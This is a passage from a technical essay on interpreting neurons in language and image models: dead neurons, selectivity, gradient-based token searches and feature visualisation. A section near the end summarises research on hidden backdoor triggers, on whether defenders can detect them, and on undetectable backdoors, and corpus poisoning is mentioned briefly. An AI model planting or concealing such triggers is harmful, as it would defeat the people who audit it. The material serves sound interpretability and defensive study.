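The team then examined Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that its developer trained with Muon. Of its 524,288 neurons, 5,633 were dead on educational web text, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. More than 99 per cent of these were also dead on general web text, code and mathematics. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28 per cent of the first layer's neurons were dead, again almost the same ones on every dataset.

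Neurons specialised on programming terms should have activated on code, so this result is evidence that the dead neurons don't have triggers specific to one of these kinds of text. It doesn't rule out a neuron that responds only to a phrase occurring once in a billion tokens, because that neuron would probably look dead on all four datasets.

Another problem is that Dewulf and colleagues' definition of "dead" could include highly selective neurons. It requires a very small gradient signal and a root-mean-square activation below 5 per cent of the layer's median. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in a million and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of only 0.01, so it could easily meet both conditions while being a perfect detector. The team calls this part of its work preliminary, and the finding can't directly explain OPT's dead neurons because OPT is older than Muon.

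Counts also depend on the training objective and the length of the sample. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), more than 30 per cent of neurons were inactive in models trained with a recommended penalty on activity, and stronger penalties raised the share. Each count covered only about a million tokens, so a neuron that responds only to a word occurring on average once per million tokens would appear inactive in more than a third of such samples.

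Less is known about SAE latents that are very rarely active, and they raise the same difficulty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if its activation stays negligible for 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. By the calculation above, a latent with no observed activity over 10 million tokens could still be active on up to 3 tokens in 10 million, and over 50 million tokens the limit falls to 0.6 in 10 million. The paper warns that counts based on a single batch often mark rare but meaningful latents as dead.

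It also measures a recovery rate, the share of dead latents that become active in the next window. During training, a latent can recover because an input that activates it appeared or because its weights changed. Repeating the measurement with frozen weights would isolate the first cause.

### Neurons that respond to many phrases

Results for phrases are less clear-cut than those for single tokens. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given property was present in the text using only a few neurons, sometimes only one.

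In one set of tests, 21 compound terms such as "prime factors" and "social security" were used to look for neurons that were active on the pair but not when either word had a different partner. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. But the same neurons were active on many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases.

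Gurnee and colleagues explain why sharing neurons works well for phrases. Only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so two phrases that share a neuron never activate it at the same position. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons and could represent 2,048 phrases with one neuron each. It has 1.4 billion sets of three neurons, though overlap between sets makes the usable number smaller. The team found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond to mostly different phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

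Such neurons can still be highly selective. If a neuron responds to 1,000 unrelated pairs of tokens, it responds to 0.00004 per cent of the 2.5 billion possible pairs. But a search then has 1,000 possible answers to find instead of one.

The same study found neurons that appear to respond to a single concept, mostly in middle layers. One is active on French text, another on patent documents, and a third on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron is active on the keyword "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go. Silencing one French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French by 8 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for one in the largest model. These neurons are active on too many inputs to be the kind Bäuerle and Wexler meant.

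Voita and colleagues found neurons in early layers that are dedicated to single words, while Gurnee and colleagues found early neurons shared among unrelated phrases. These results are compatible because there are far fewer words than phrases, and because the single-word neurons are a small minority even in the largest OPT model Voita and colleagues tested. That model is ten times the size of the largest Pythia model Gurnee and colleagues tested. Neither study shows how many neurons respond to one phrase and nothing else.

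### Selective at high activation, mixed at lower activation

Neuron 111 also shows that a list of top passages can be misleading. The English phrases activate it, but less strongly than German words beginning with "Schönhe". Gurnee and colleagues looked at the twenty most activating passages in 10 billion tokens, and sixteen contained those German words. Someone who saw only that list would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German.

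An invented neuron makes the effect easier to see. Suppose it has the following activations over 10 million tokens.

| Activation | Number of tokens | Number that are "school" | Share that are "school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| 0 to 4 | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |

The top twenty passages all contain "school", and activation maximisation would probably return "school" too. But "school" accounts for only 680 of the 8,440 activations, or 8 per cent, so the neuron fails the test for a token detector by a wide margin. "School" accounts for 64 per cent of activations with a threshold of 4, and all of them with a threshold of 8.

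Balanced test sets can hide the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of a neuron's activations that are correct with the share of targets that activate it, and a perfect score is 1. But in running text, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. Most of the others were on section titles.

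A neuron can look more selective for titles in a balanced sample than it is in real text, because titles make up very little of real text. Suppose a neuron is active on 98 per cent of title tokens and 2 per cent of other tokens. In a sample of 1,000 of each, it looks like a nearly perfect title detector. If other tokens are a hundred times as common, a sample with 1,000 title tokens has 100,000 others, and the neuron is active on 980 title tokens and 2,000 others. Voita and colleagues' conditions avoid this error because they use the frequencies of real text.

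### Inputs that nobody tested

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with brain cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The best-known cell responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places, according to the review *Perceptual and contextual awareness*.

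Even this cell had exceptions. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the cell did not respond to Aniston standing next to her former husband, Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

The more basic difficulty is that a patient can look at only about 100 pictures. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, 2006) estimated how many other things such cells would respond to, using recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions in which patients saw 88 pictures on average. Their best estimate was that a cell responds to 0.54 per cent of the things a person can recognise. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

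A cell like that would often look far more selective in an experiment. If it responds to each picture with probability 0.0054, then out of 88 pictures:

- the chance of no response is 0.9946⁸⁸, or about 62 per cent;
- the chance of exactly one response is 88 × 0.0054 × 0.9946⁸⁷, or about 30 per cent;
- the chance of two or more is about 8 per cent.

Nearly four in five of the cells that respond to any picture would respond to only one. Each of those cells would seem to represent one person or place, even though dozens of other things would also activate it.

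The figure of 50 to 150 is an average for the recorded population, though *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) applies it to the Aniston cell itself. The figure also depends on several assumptions. Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells are equally selective, but their model predicts about 16 responsive cells in a typical session and they found about 8. Defining a response as three standard deviations above baseline, instead of five, raises the estimate from 0.54 to 1.2 per cent. Waydo and colleagues also regard their figures as upper limits, partly because many cells near the electrodes never fired at all, which poses the same puzzle as dead neurons.

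Artificial networks can be tested much more thoroughly. Gale and colleagues trained small networks to sort patterns of 500 bits into ten classes and checked each hidden unit on every pattern in the dataset. Usually no more than 10 per cent of the hidden units separated one class from all the others without exception. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the average number of such units from 18 to 74 at its highest setting, so selectivity depends partly on how a network is trained. Even this test covered only the hundreds of patterns in the dataset, out of 2⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs.

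A complete test is easy for one group of language-model neurons, the MLP neurons in Pythia's first layer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these neurons depend only on the current token, because the attention block runs in parallel with the MLP and its output doesn't reach them. About 50,000 forward passes, one for each token in the vocabulary, therefore show everything that can activate such a neuron. In later layers, activations also depend on context, so testing single tokens is not enough.

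A bigger corpus is the usual substitute. *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations* (Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, 2021) ran 82 million sentences through BERT and kept the 10,000 that most activated each unit. It found one unit that responds strongly to mentions of the United States and another that responds to the Olympics. These units are coordinates of BERT's running vector, each of which sums contributions from many neurons, so the study doesn't measure how selective BERT's MLP neurons are.

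The team's scoring also favours broad responses. It averages a unit's value over all the tokens in a sentence, so a value of 10 on one word adds 2.5 to the score of a four-word sentence and 0.5 to that of a twenty-word one. For a unit tuned to a single word, the scoring would mostly pick out short sentences containing that word and could miss long ones.

Oba and colleagues also tracked how quickly each unit's list of its top 1,000 sentences settled, using 40 million sentences from Wikipedia. After about 2 million sentences, they judged that 96 per cent of the average list was fixed and that researchers could stop early. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if sentences arrive in random order, the next 100,000 after the first 2 million should supply about 5 per cent of the top 1,000 for any unit. By the end of the 40 million, only about 5 per cent of the early list would remain.

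The exceptions were a few units with very specific preferences, including the United States unit, whose lists kept changing often even after millions of sentences. Inputs that strongly activate these units may be concentrated in particular articles, in which case the top of a list depends heavily on whether the corpus includes those articles.

### Models without a clear "off"

Counts for newer models are harder to compare with OPT's because few of these models use ReLU. Most use GELU or the similar SiLU. A GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.5 has an activation of about −0.15, and one with −3 has about −0.004. Almost every neuron therefore has a non-zero activation on almost every token, so Voita and colleagues' definition of an active neuron no longer works.

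Small negative activations that researchers could treat as "off" sometimes matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative pre-activations to zero in a small group of neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. Doing this to 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which means they became much worse at predicting text. Doing it to 1 per cent reduced their accuracy on grammar tests more than changing a far larger number of other neurons did, even though the overall damage was the same. In a Pythia model, one such neuron has negative pre-activations for both "for" and "the", but the values are very different. A survey that counts only positive activations would record that neuron as inactive on both words.

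The second weighted sum that many current models use complicates matters further. If g is the first sum and u the second, the activation is

a = σ(g) × u

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the activations of such neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B are mostly close to zero, with long tails in both the positive and negative directions. In the neuron it examines most closely, u is positive and negative about equally often when g is positive. A neuron like that can have two sets of inputs that activate it strongly, one for each tail, and a search for the largest activation would find only the positive set. A survey of selectivity would need a threshold for each tail, and its counts would depend on both thresholds.

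### Why study neurons when SAE latents exist

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to study neurons as well as SAE latents, even if neurons are often shared among unrelated phrases and lack a clear off state. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that can reproduce a model's behaviour while every other unit stays at its average value.

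About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the contributions of many neurons, instead of individual neurons. Circuits made of those outputs needed about a hundred times as many units.

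Neurons also have practical advantages over SAEs. They are already part of the model, so they require no extra training, and they leave no reconstruction error. The part of a vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a sizeable effect for that question and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, including neurons related to Texas and to capitals. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions of this kind that they tested.

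The neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily highly selective. The agreement test uses only four sentence templates, and a neuron that matters there may be active on much other text. One of the neurons that help the model answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

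## What a gradient can reveal about a selective neuron

The largest OPT model contains thousands of token detectors, so neurons as specialised as Bäuerle and Wexler supposed exist, at least in that family. This doesn't show that gradients can lead to the tokens that activate them. Selectivity describes a neuron's activations on real tokens, while a gradient describes how the activation changes right next to one point in embedding space, where there are usually no other tokens. Two neurons can therefore have the same activation on every token in the vocabulary and still have very different gradients.

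### The token gradient

Token-swapping searches only ever run the model on real tokens, but they choose which swaps to test with a calculation that lets the entries of the one-hot vector vary freely. Let x_v be the entry for token v at one position. The embedding is then a sum over the vocabulary:

e = Σ_v x_v e_v

By the chain rule, the activation f changes with each entry at the rate

∂f/∂x_v = ∇f(e) · e_v

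In practice, a model's code looks up the token's row directly instead of multiplying, but Cardoso and colleagues point out that only the multiplication has a gradient.

Replacing token a with token b lowers x_a from 1 to 0 and raises x_b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in activation is

∂f/∂x_b − ∂f/∂x_a = ∇f(e_a) · (e_b − e_a)

This estimate is the token gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a news classifier's label from "World" (57 per cent confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95 per cent). Testing every possible character at every position directly takes one run of the classifier per change. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these changes from one forward pass and one backward pass.

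The saving is larger with a language model's vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, a backward pass produces 768 numbers for each position, and multiplying them by the embedding matrix gives an estimate for each of the 50,257 tokens. A ten-token prompt has about half a million possible single-token swaps, and one backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of each.

The true effect of a swap depends on the slope along the whole straight line from a to b:

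f(e_b) − f(e_a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(e_a + t(e_b − e_a)) · (e_b − e_a) dt

The token gradient uses only the slope at the start of the line, where t = 0. It is exact if f is linear along the line. Otherwise it is exact only if the average slope along the line happens to equal the slope at the start.

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, write that such estimates assume the function is nearly linear around the current input and all the other tokens stay fixed. They think that neither assumption usually holds, yet attacks that use the estimates usually succeed. This is likely in part because many inputs can fool a classifier, but a token detector may respond to only one token.

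### A token detector that one gradient can find

The following neuron is as selective as possible, but the token that activates it is still easy to find. Its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the embedding's components plus a bias, z = w · e + b, with w = (1, 0) and b = −3. In an invented vocabulary of four tokens, only "primary" gives a positive pre-activation. The last three columns show the changes the token gradient predicts for a search starting at "the".

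| Token | Embedding | z | ReLU activation | Predicted change in z | Predicted change in ReLU | Predicted change in GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 | +5 | 0 | −0.0025 |
| elementary | (2.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | +3.5 | 0 | −0.0018 |
| cat | (1, −2) | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −0.0010 |
| the | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of z is w everywhere, so the predicted changes in z are exact. One backward pass from any starting token ranks "primary" first. The ReLU activation has zero slope at "the", so its gradient there predicts no change for any token swap and doesn't show which token activates the neuron.

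GELU is worse than ReLU here because its slope is negative when the pre-activation z is below about −0.75. At z = −4 the slope is about −0.0005, so moving towards "primary" appears to lower the activation. "Primary" therefore has the lowest token gradient score of the four tokens, although swapping it in would raise the GELU activation by 0.84.

Both problems disappear if the search maximises the pre-activation instead. For ReLU, the token with the highest pre-activation also has the highest activation. The same is true for GELU as long as some token makes the pre-activation positive. A search can also start from a passage that already activates the neuron. Cardoso and colleagues maximise an SAE latent's activation after its nonlinearity, which is zero on most inputs, but the first stage of their search uses no gradients. The gated neurons in many newer models are harder to handle because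 their activation is a product of two terms, with no single pre-activation to maximise.

Perfect selectivity of this kind is possible even with a large vocabulary. If 50,000 embeddings of length 1 point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine between one embedding and its closest neighbour is typically about 0.15. A neuron whose weights equal the embedding of "primary" and whose bias is −0.5 then has a pre-activation of 0.5 on "primary" and about −0.35 or lower on every other token. Real embeddings are closer together, and "Primary" might come close to the threshold, but the gradient of the pre-activation would still rank every token correctly.

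The nearest real case is Pythia's first layer, where each neuron depends only on the current token. A normalisation step before these neurons divides each embedding by roughly its own length. But the token gradient divides every embedding by the length of the current token's embedding, so it overrates tokens with long embeddings. If all the embeddings have similar lengths, the gradient's ranking of tokens should be nearly right.

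Selectivity alone therefore doesn't make gradient-based search fail. Here, "elementary" has an activation of zero, but its pre-activation still rises steadily towards the right answer. The low activations of the neighbours of "for" in Bäuerle and Wexler's example could likewise have hidden a rising pre-activation.

### How the width of the peak matters

In other cases, the function really is flat far from its peak. A standard example is a bell-shaped bump centred on the embedding c of the neuron's favourite token:

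f(e) = exp(−|e − c|² / 2s²)

The activation is 1 at the centre, and the width s sets how quickly it falls. At distance r from the centre, the slope towards it is

(r / s²) exp(−r² / 2s²)

| Width s | Activation at distance 5 | Slope at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

Reducing the width from 3 to 1 makes the slope at distance 5 about 7,400 times smaller. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent on a free embedding would need about 24 steps to move from distance 5 to distance 1 on the wide bump, and about 12,000 on the narrow one.

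A small slope does not necessarily hinder a token-swapping search, however, because the search uses the gradient only to rank tokens, and multiplying every estimate by the same tiny positive number does not change the ranking. Many optimisers for continuous inputs also rescale small gradients, and the gradient of the narrow bump still points directly toward c.

A small slope is a problem when something else contributes to the objective. Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for improbable text from the activation, and a slope of 0.00002 would have almost no influence beside that penalty. The neuron may also respond weakly to other features. If its response to one of them has a slope of 0.001 at the current input, that response dominates the ranking, even if its peak is far lower.

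A wide bump can also be selective. If the closest other token is at distance 5 from c, the bump with s = 3 has an activation of only 0.25 on that token. With a threshold of half the maximum, it therefore responds to one token, as the bump with s = 1 does, but its slope at that distance is still easy for a search to follow. A bump is hard to find when it is narrow compared with its distance from the search's current position.

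### When the gradient ranks the wrong token first

Even when the gradient points in the right direction, it does not show how far to go. If the bump is at c = (5, 0) with s = 1 and the search starts at the origin, the gradient there is about (0.00002, 0), so the predicted gain from a swap is proportional to the new token's first coordinate.

| Token's embedding | Predicted change | Actual activation |
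|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), the ideal token | 0.00009 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 0.00011 | practically 0 |
| (9, 0) | 0.00017 | 0.0003 |

A linear estimate ranks the ideal token last. The estimate keeps rising beyond the peak, so any token whose first coordinate is above 5 outranks the ideal one at the centre. Adding the curvature at the origin to the estimate doesn't help, because the function curves upwards there, and the token at (9, 0) still ranks above the ideal one.

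If the search tests only the top-ranked swap, it tries (9, 0), finds that the activation rises from 0.000004 to 0.0003, and moves there. The gradient now points back towards the centre, but the top-ranked swap is the one that goes furthest in that direction, which is the return to the origin. The forward pass shows that this would lower the activation, so the search rejects it and stays at (9, 0).

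One permitted swap from the token at (9, 0) would raise the activation to 1, so that token is not a local optimum. The search stops there because its shortlist is too short. Testing all three alternatives at the origin would have found the answer immediately.

This is why token-swapping methods combine gradients with forward passes. Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues both shortlist 512 tokens, then run the model on a sample of the resulting swaps. That is about 1 per cent of the vocabulary in the Pythia model that Thompson and colleagues studied, but 0.2 per cent in Gemma 2, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The gradient can rank a good token much too low and still shortlist it, as long as the token stays in the top 512. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) found that the gradient identified the best swap 9 per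 cent of the time in text-retrieval models.

### Triggers that need two tokens at once

A conjunction trigger can defeat a search even if every estimate is exact. Let x_A be 1 if token A is in the first position and 0 otherwise, let y_B be the same for token B in the second position, and let the activation be their product:

f = x_A × y_B

The slopes are ∂f/∂x_A = y_B and ∂f/∂y_B = x_A. If neither token is present, both slopes are zero, so the token gradient correctly predicts that swapping in A alone won't raise the activation. Testing single swaps with forward passes doesn't help either, because all of the roughly 100,000 possible swaps leave the activation at zero. Once B is present, the slope for A is 1, so the gradient identifies A.

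*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in Thompson and colleagues' method. The method changes one token at a time, but reaching text that is both fluent and strongly activating may require several coordinated changes.

Gradients still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find what activates a product like this. A search that tries random pairs of tokens and measures only the activation needs about 2.5 billion attempts on average with GPT-2's vocabulary. If it also computes the gradient each time, it needs only one of the two tokens to be right, because the gradient then identifies the other, and this takes about 25,000 attempts. For three tokens, two must be right by chance, so the average is about 840 million attempts, compared with 127 trillion without gradients. For longer phrases, random starts are impractical even with gradients.

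A softened input appears to avoid the problem because it contains a little of every token. In a uniform mixture over 50,000 tokens, x_A and y_B are both 0.00002, so the slopes for A and B are also 0.00002, while the slope for any irrelevant token is zero. In this idealised case, a single gradient is enough to identify both halves of the trigger.

A real neuron would also have small slopes towards many irrelevant tokens. If those slopes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.000005, the largest of 50,000 will typically be about as large as the slope for A. More interference than that is likely to hide the trigger. With a three-token trigger, the slope for each correct token shrinks to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Annealing can then discard the right token, as it discarded H in the invented example of a false peak, though for a different reason.

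Whether a conjunction is hard to find depends on how the network computes it. A single ReLU neuron can detect A and B together with the pre-activation

z = x_A + y_B − 1.5

Suppose a neuron is active only when tokens A and B are both present, with an activation of 0.5. Swapping in A alone raises its pre-activation z from −1.5 to −0.5, so a search on the pre-activation can find the two tokens one at a time. If an earlier layer instead detects the pair and outputs zero until both tokens are present, the later neuron's pre-activation doesn't change when only one of them appears. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found could work in either way, and their activations on the complete phrase are not enough to tell which.

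### A condition under which gradients are reliable

The mathematics also gives a general condition for a good estimate. If the gradient of f changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the error in the estimated effect of a swap across distance D is at most

½ L D²

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, use this kind of smoothness condition to analyse a method for drawing random samples of discrete data. Their method uses gradients to propose single changes and then accepts or rejects each one with an exact calculation. They prove that, per step, it is roughly at least c times as efficient as a method that computes the effect of every change exactly, where

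c = exp(−½ L D²)

One example is the Ising model, a grid of binary variables in which neighbours influence each other. With weak connections, L is at most 0.8 and a single change covers a distance of 1, so c is 0.67 however large the grid is. The exact method would have to evaluate a change to every variable at each step, so the loss of a third is small by comparison.

For the bell-shaped bump, L is 1/s². With swaps of up to distance 5, c is 0.25 if s = 3 and 0.000004 if s = 1. For the linear pre-activation, L is zero and c is 1, even though its neuron is perfectly selective. The theorem is about sampling, and a low c means only that the theorem guarantees little. A search may still succeed, as the shortlist example shows.

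Grathwohl and colleagues also note that many continuous functions can agree on the same discrete inputs. For example, x and x² are equal when x is 0 or 1, but their slopes differ. The slope of x is always 1, which correctly predicts the effect of switching between 0 and 1. The slope of x² is 0 at x = 0, which predicts no effect, and 2 at x = 1, which overstates it. They recommend using the function whose gradient changes most slowly.

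A researcher studying a trained model has little such choice beyond whether to use the activation or the pre-activation, because the network's layers already fix its output for every mixture of embeddings. The values between tokens are by-products of training on real tokens, and the training objective doesn't directly require them to be smooth.

### What no efficient search can guarantee

Some activating inputs may be impractical to find by any method, with or without gradients. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in an allowed set makes a ReLU network produce an output in a given range. Deciding whether any input can raise a neuron above 8 is a problem of this kind. A proposed input is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can find an activating input efficiently in every case.

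The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this type, called 3-SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can compute whether this clause holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + 1 − r))

The result is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, and 1 in the other seven cases. For n clauses, a final ReLU neuron can add up the n results and subtract n − 1. If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron is active only if every clause holds. Katz and colleagues add more neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1, but the simple version resembles a text with a choice of two tokens at each position.

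If a puzzle with 100 variables has one solution, this neuron is active on one input in about 10³⁰. Its pre-activation rises with every clause that becomes true, even while the neuron is inactive. But a search that changes one variable at a time can reach a point where every change makes at least as many clauses false as it makes true. The search is then stuck at a local optimum, and a longer shortlist would not help.

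Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether the output ever exceeds a given bound is just as hard even for a deep network with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

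The problem stays hard even if a slightly weaker input is acceptable. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds networks whose maximum output is m/3 if all m clauses of a puzzle can hold together. If at most nine tenths of the clauses can hold, the maximum is at most 90 per cent as large. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, and an efficient method that always came within 10 per cent of the maximum would do it. The paper's main theorem is that exact checking stays hard in the worst case after small random changes to all the weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on perfectly balanced weights.

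These results concern the hardest networks someone could construct. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, since one can try every combination of active and inactive neurons (about a million for twenty neurons) and solve a simple linear problem for each.

Even without such a limit, a solver can do much better in practice than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested theirs on 45 networks trained to avoid aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, yet the solver proved several properties because it could ignore many of them. But language models are far too large for this solver. The largest OPT model has more than two million MLP neurons, each of which acts at every position in the text.

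### Hidden triggers and ordinary training

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the task of recognising a trigger, which appears easier than finding one. An attacker chooses a function, and a trigger is then picked at random. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

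With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class of allowed functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers. The most selective functions, which output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, form one of the simplest classes, with a d of only 1. For a given class, rarer triggers are also easier for this defender to recognise, because the altered function departs from the usual pattern on so few inputs.

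Decision trees are an even clearer case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf that comes after 20 tests receives about one random input in a million. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can recognise a trigger by checking whether the input ends at an unusually deep leaf. Finding an input that reaches such a leaf is also trivial, since the path back to the root shows the required result of each test. Someone who could only run the tree on random inputs would need about a million attempts to reach a leaf 20 tests deep.

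Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, more flexible kinds of model can contain undetectable triggers. Christiano and colleagues prove a result of this type, but they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction they use. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, with a mechanism that is hard to understand even though nobody hid it.

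The training text already contains the phrase that a researcher later has to search for. If "social security" appears thousands of times in that text, gradient descent can adjust a neuron each time the two words occur together, without having to find the pair by changing one word at a time. So even if gradient descent taught a neuron to detect a phrase, gradient ascent may not be able to recover the phrase from the neuron.

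## Image networks, where the input is continuous

Units in image networks can be highly selective too, but a search can change pixel values by tiny amounts. If gradient ascent finds what activates such units, selectivity alone can't explain the failures on BERT.

### How the pixel search works

On images, raising the activation is easy, but avoiding the fine-grained noise that unconstrained ascent tends to produce is harder. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) in *Feature Visualization*, this noise seems to arise partly because many layers skip or pool pixels, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

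Researchers therefore add regularisers, which steer the search towards more natural images. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, though this also weakens real edges. Another shifts, scales and rotates the image at random before each step, which discourages patterns that activate the unit only in one exact alignment. A third searches over the inputs to a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. This gives the most lifelike results, but a recognisable face may reflect what the generator learned to draw rather than what the unit responds to.

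Olah and colleagues also describe the image as a sum of waves and let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Let c_k be the strength of wave k and s_k its typical strength in photographs. The search changes z_k, where c_k = s_k z_k, so one step of plain gradient ascent changes the wave's strength by

Δc_k = η s_k² ∂f/∂c_k

In photographs, a wave with ten times the frequency is very roughly a tenth as strong, so for the same gradient the search changes it a hundred times more slowly. The maxima stay where they were, but the search may end at a different one. The standard recipe combines this Fourier description with 2,560 steps, shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same fine-grained artefacts from unconstrained ascent, so regularisers are still necessary.

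This failure resembles what Baeumel and colleagues found when they let BERT's input embedding vary freely and reached activations that no word could produce. It differs from Bäuerle and Wexler's failure with annealing, where the activation ended too low.

### Units whose target is known

The output units of a classifier are a natural first test because training specifies what each one should respond to. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an ideal class unit would respond to roughly one photograph in a thousand. That is less selective than a detector for one token in 50,257. But nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, so the images the unit should respond to are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

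Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier ascent on four networks and obtained recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples, although they judged the pictures only by eye. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed each panel of 100 optimised images to five or six volunteers, who judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For output units of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, 71 per cent of the answers were yes. When at least 80 per cent of viewers saw an object, the object they named almost always matched the unit's class. However, the search used a generator, which helped it make realistic pictures.

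The standard method does worse on newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tested Fourier-optimised images on the same networks used to optimise them. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3 per cent of the images to the intended class, and the share ranged from 15.5 to 60.1 per cent across five networks. Misclassification can happen because the search increases the activation of one class unit without limiting the others, so an image optimised for "bee" can activate another class unit more strongly than the "bee" unit.

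DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of the network's internal features, scored 100 per cent on both networks the team tested it on. Gradient search can therefore find inputs that these networks assign to the right class, even where the standard method usually fails. VITAL scored 99.9 per cent on ResNet50, but it matches the features of real photographs instead of maximising the unit's activation, so it is poorly suited to finding a trigger that is absent from the available photographs.

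### Person neurons in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures with captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in its image network that respond to particular people and characters (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). Like the Jennifer Aniston cell, some respond to photographs, drawings and written names. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, also responds to a picture of the word "spider".

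The team checked a Donald Trump neuron most closely. They took about 650 images across its range of activations, and a person who could not see the activations sorted them into categories. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. This measures precision, the share of strong activations that have the expected cause. It would reveal few of the pictures of Trump that fail to activate the neuron, because they would be a tiny fraction of the images with activations near zero. The team therefore collected photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared the neuron's activation on each person.

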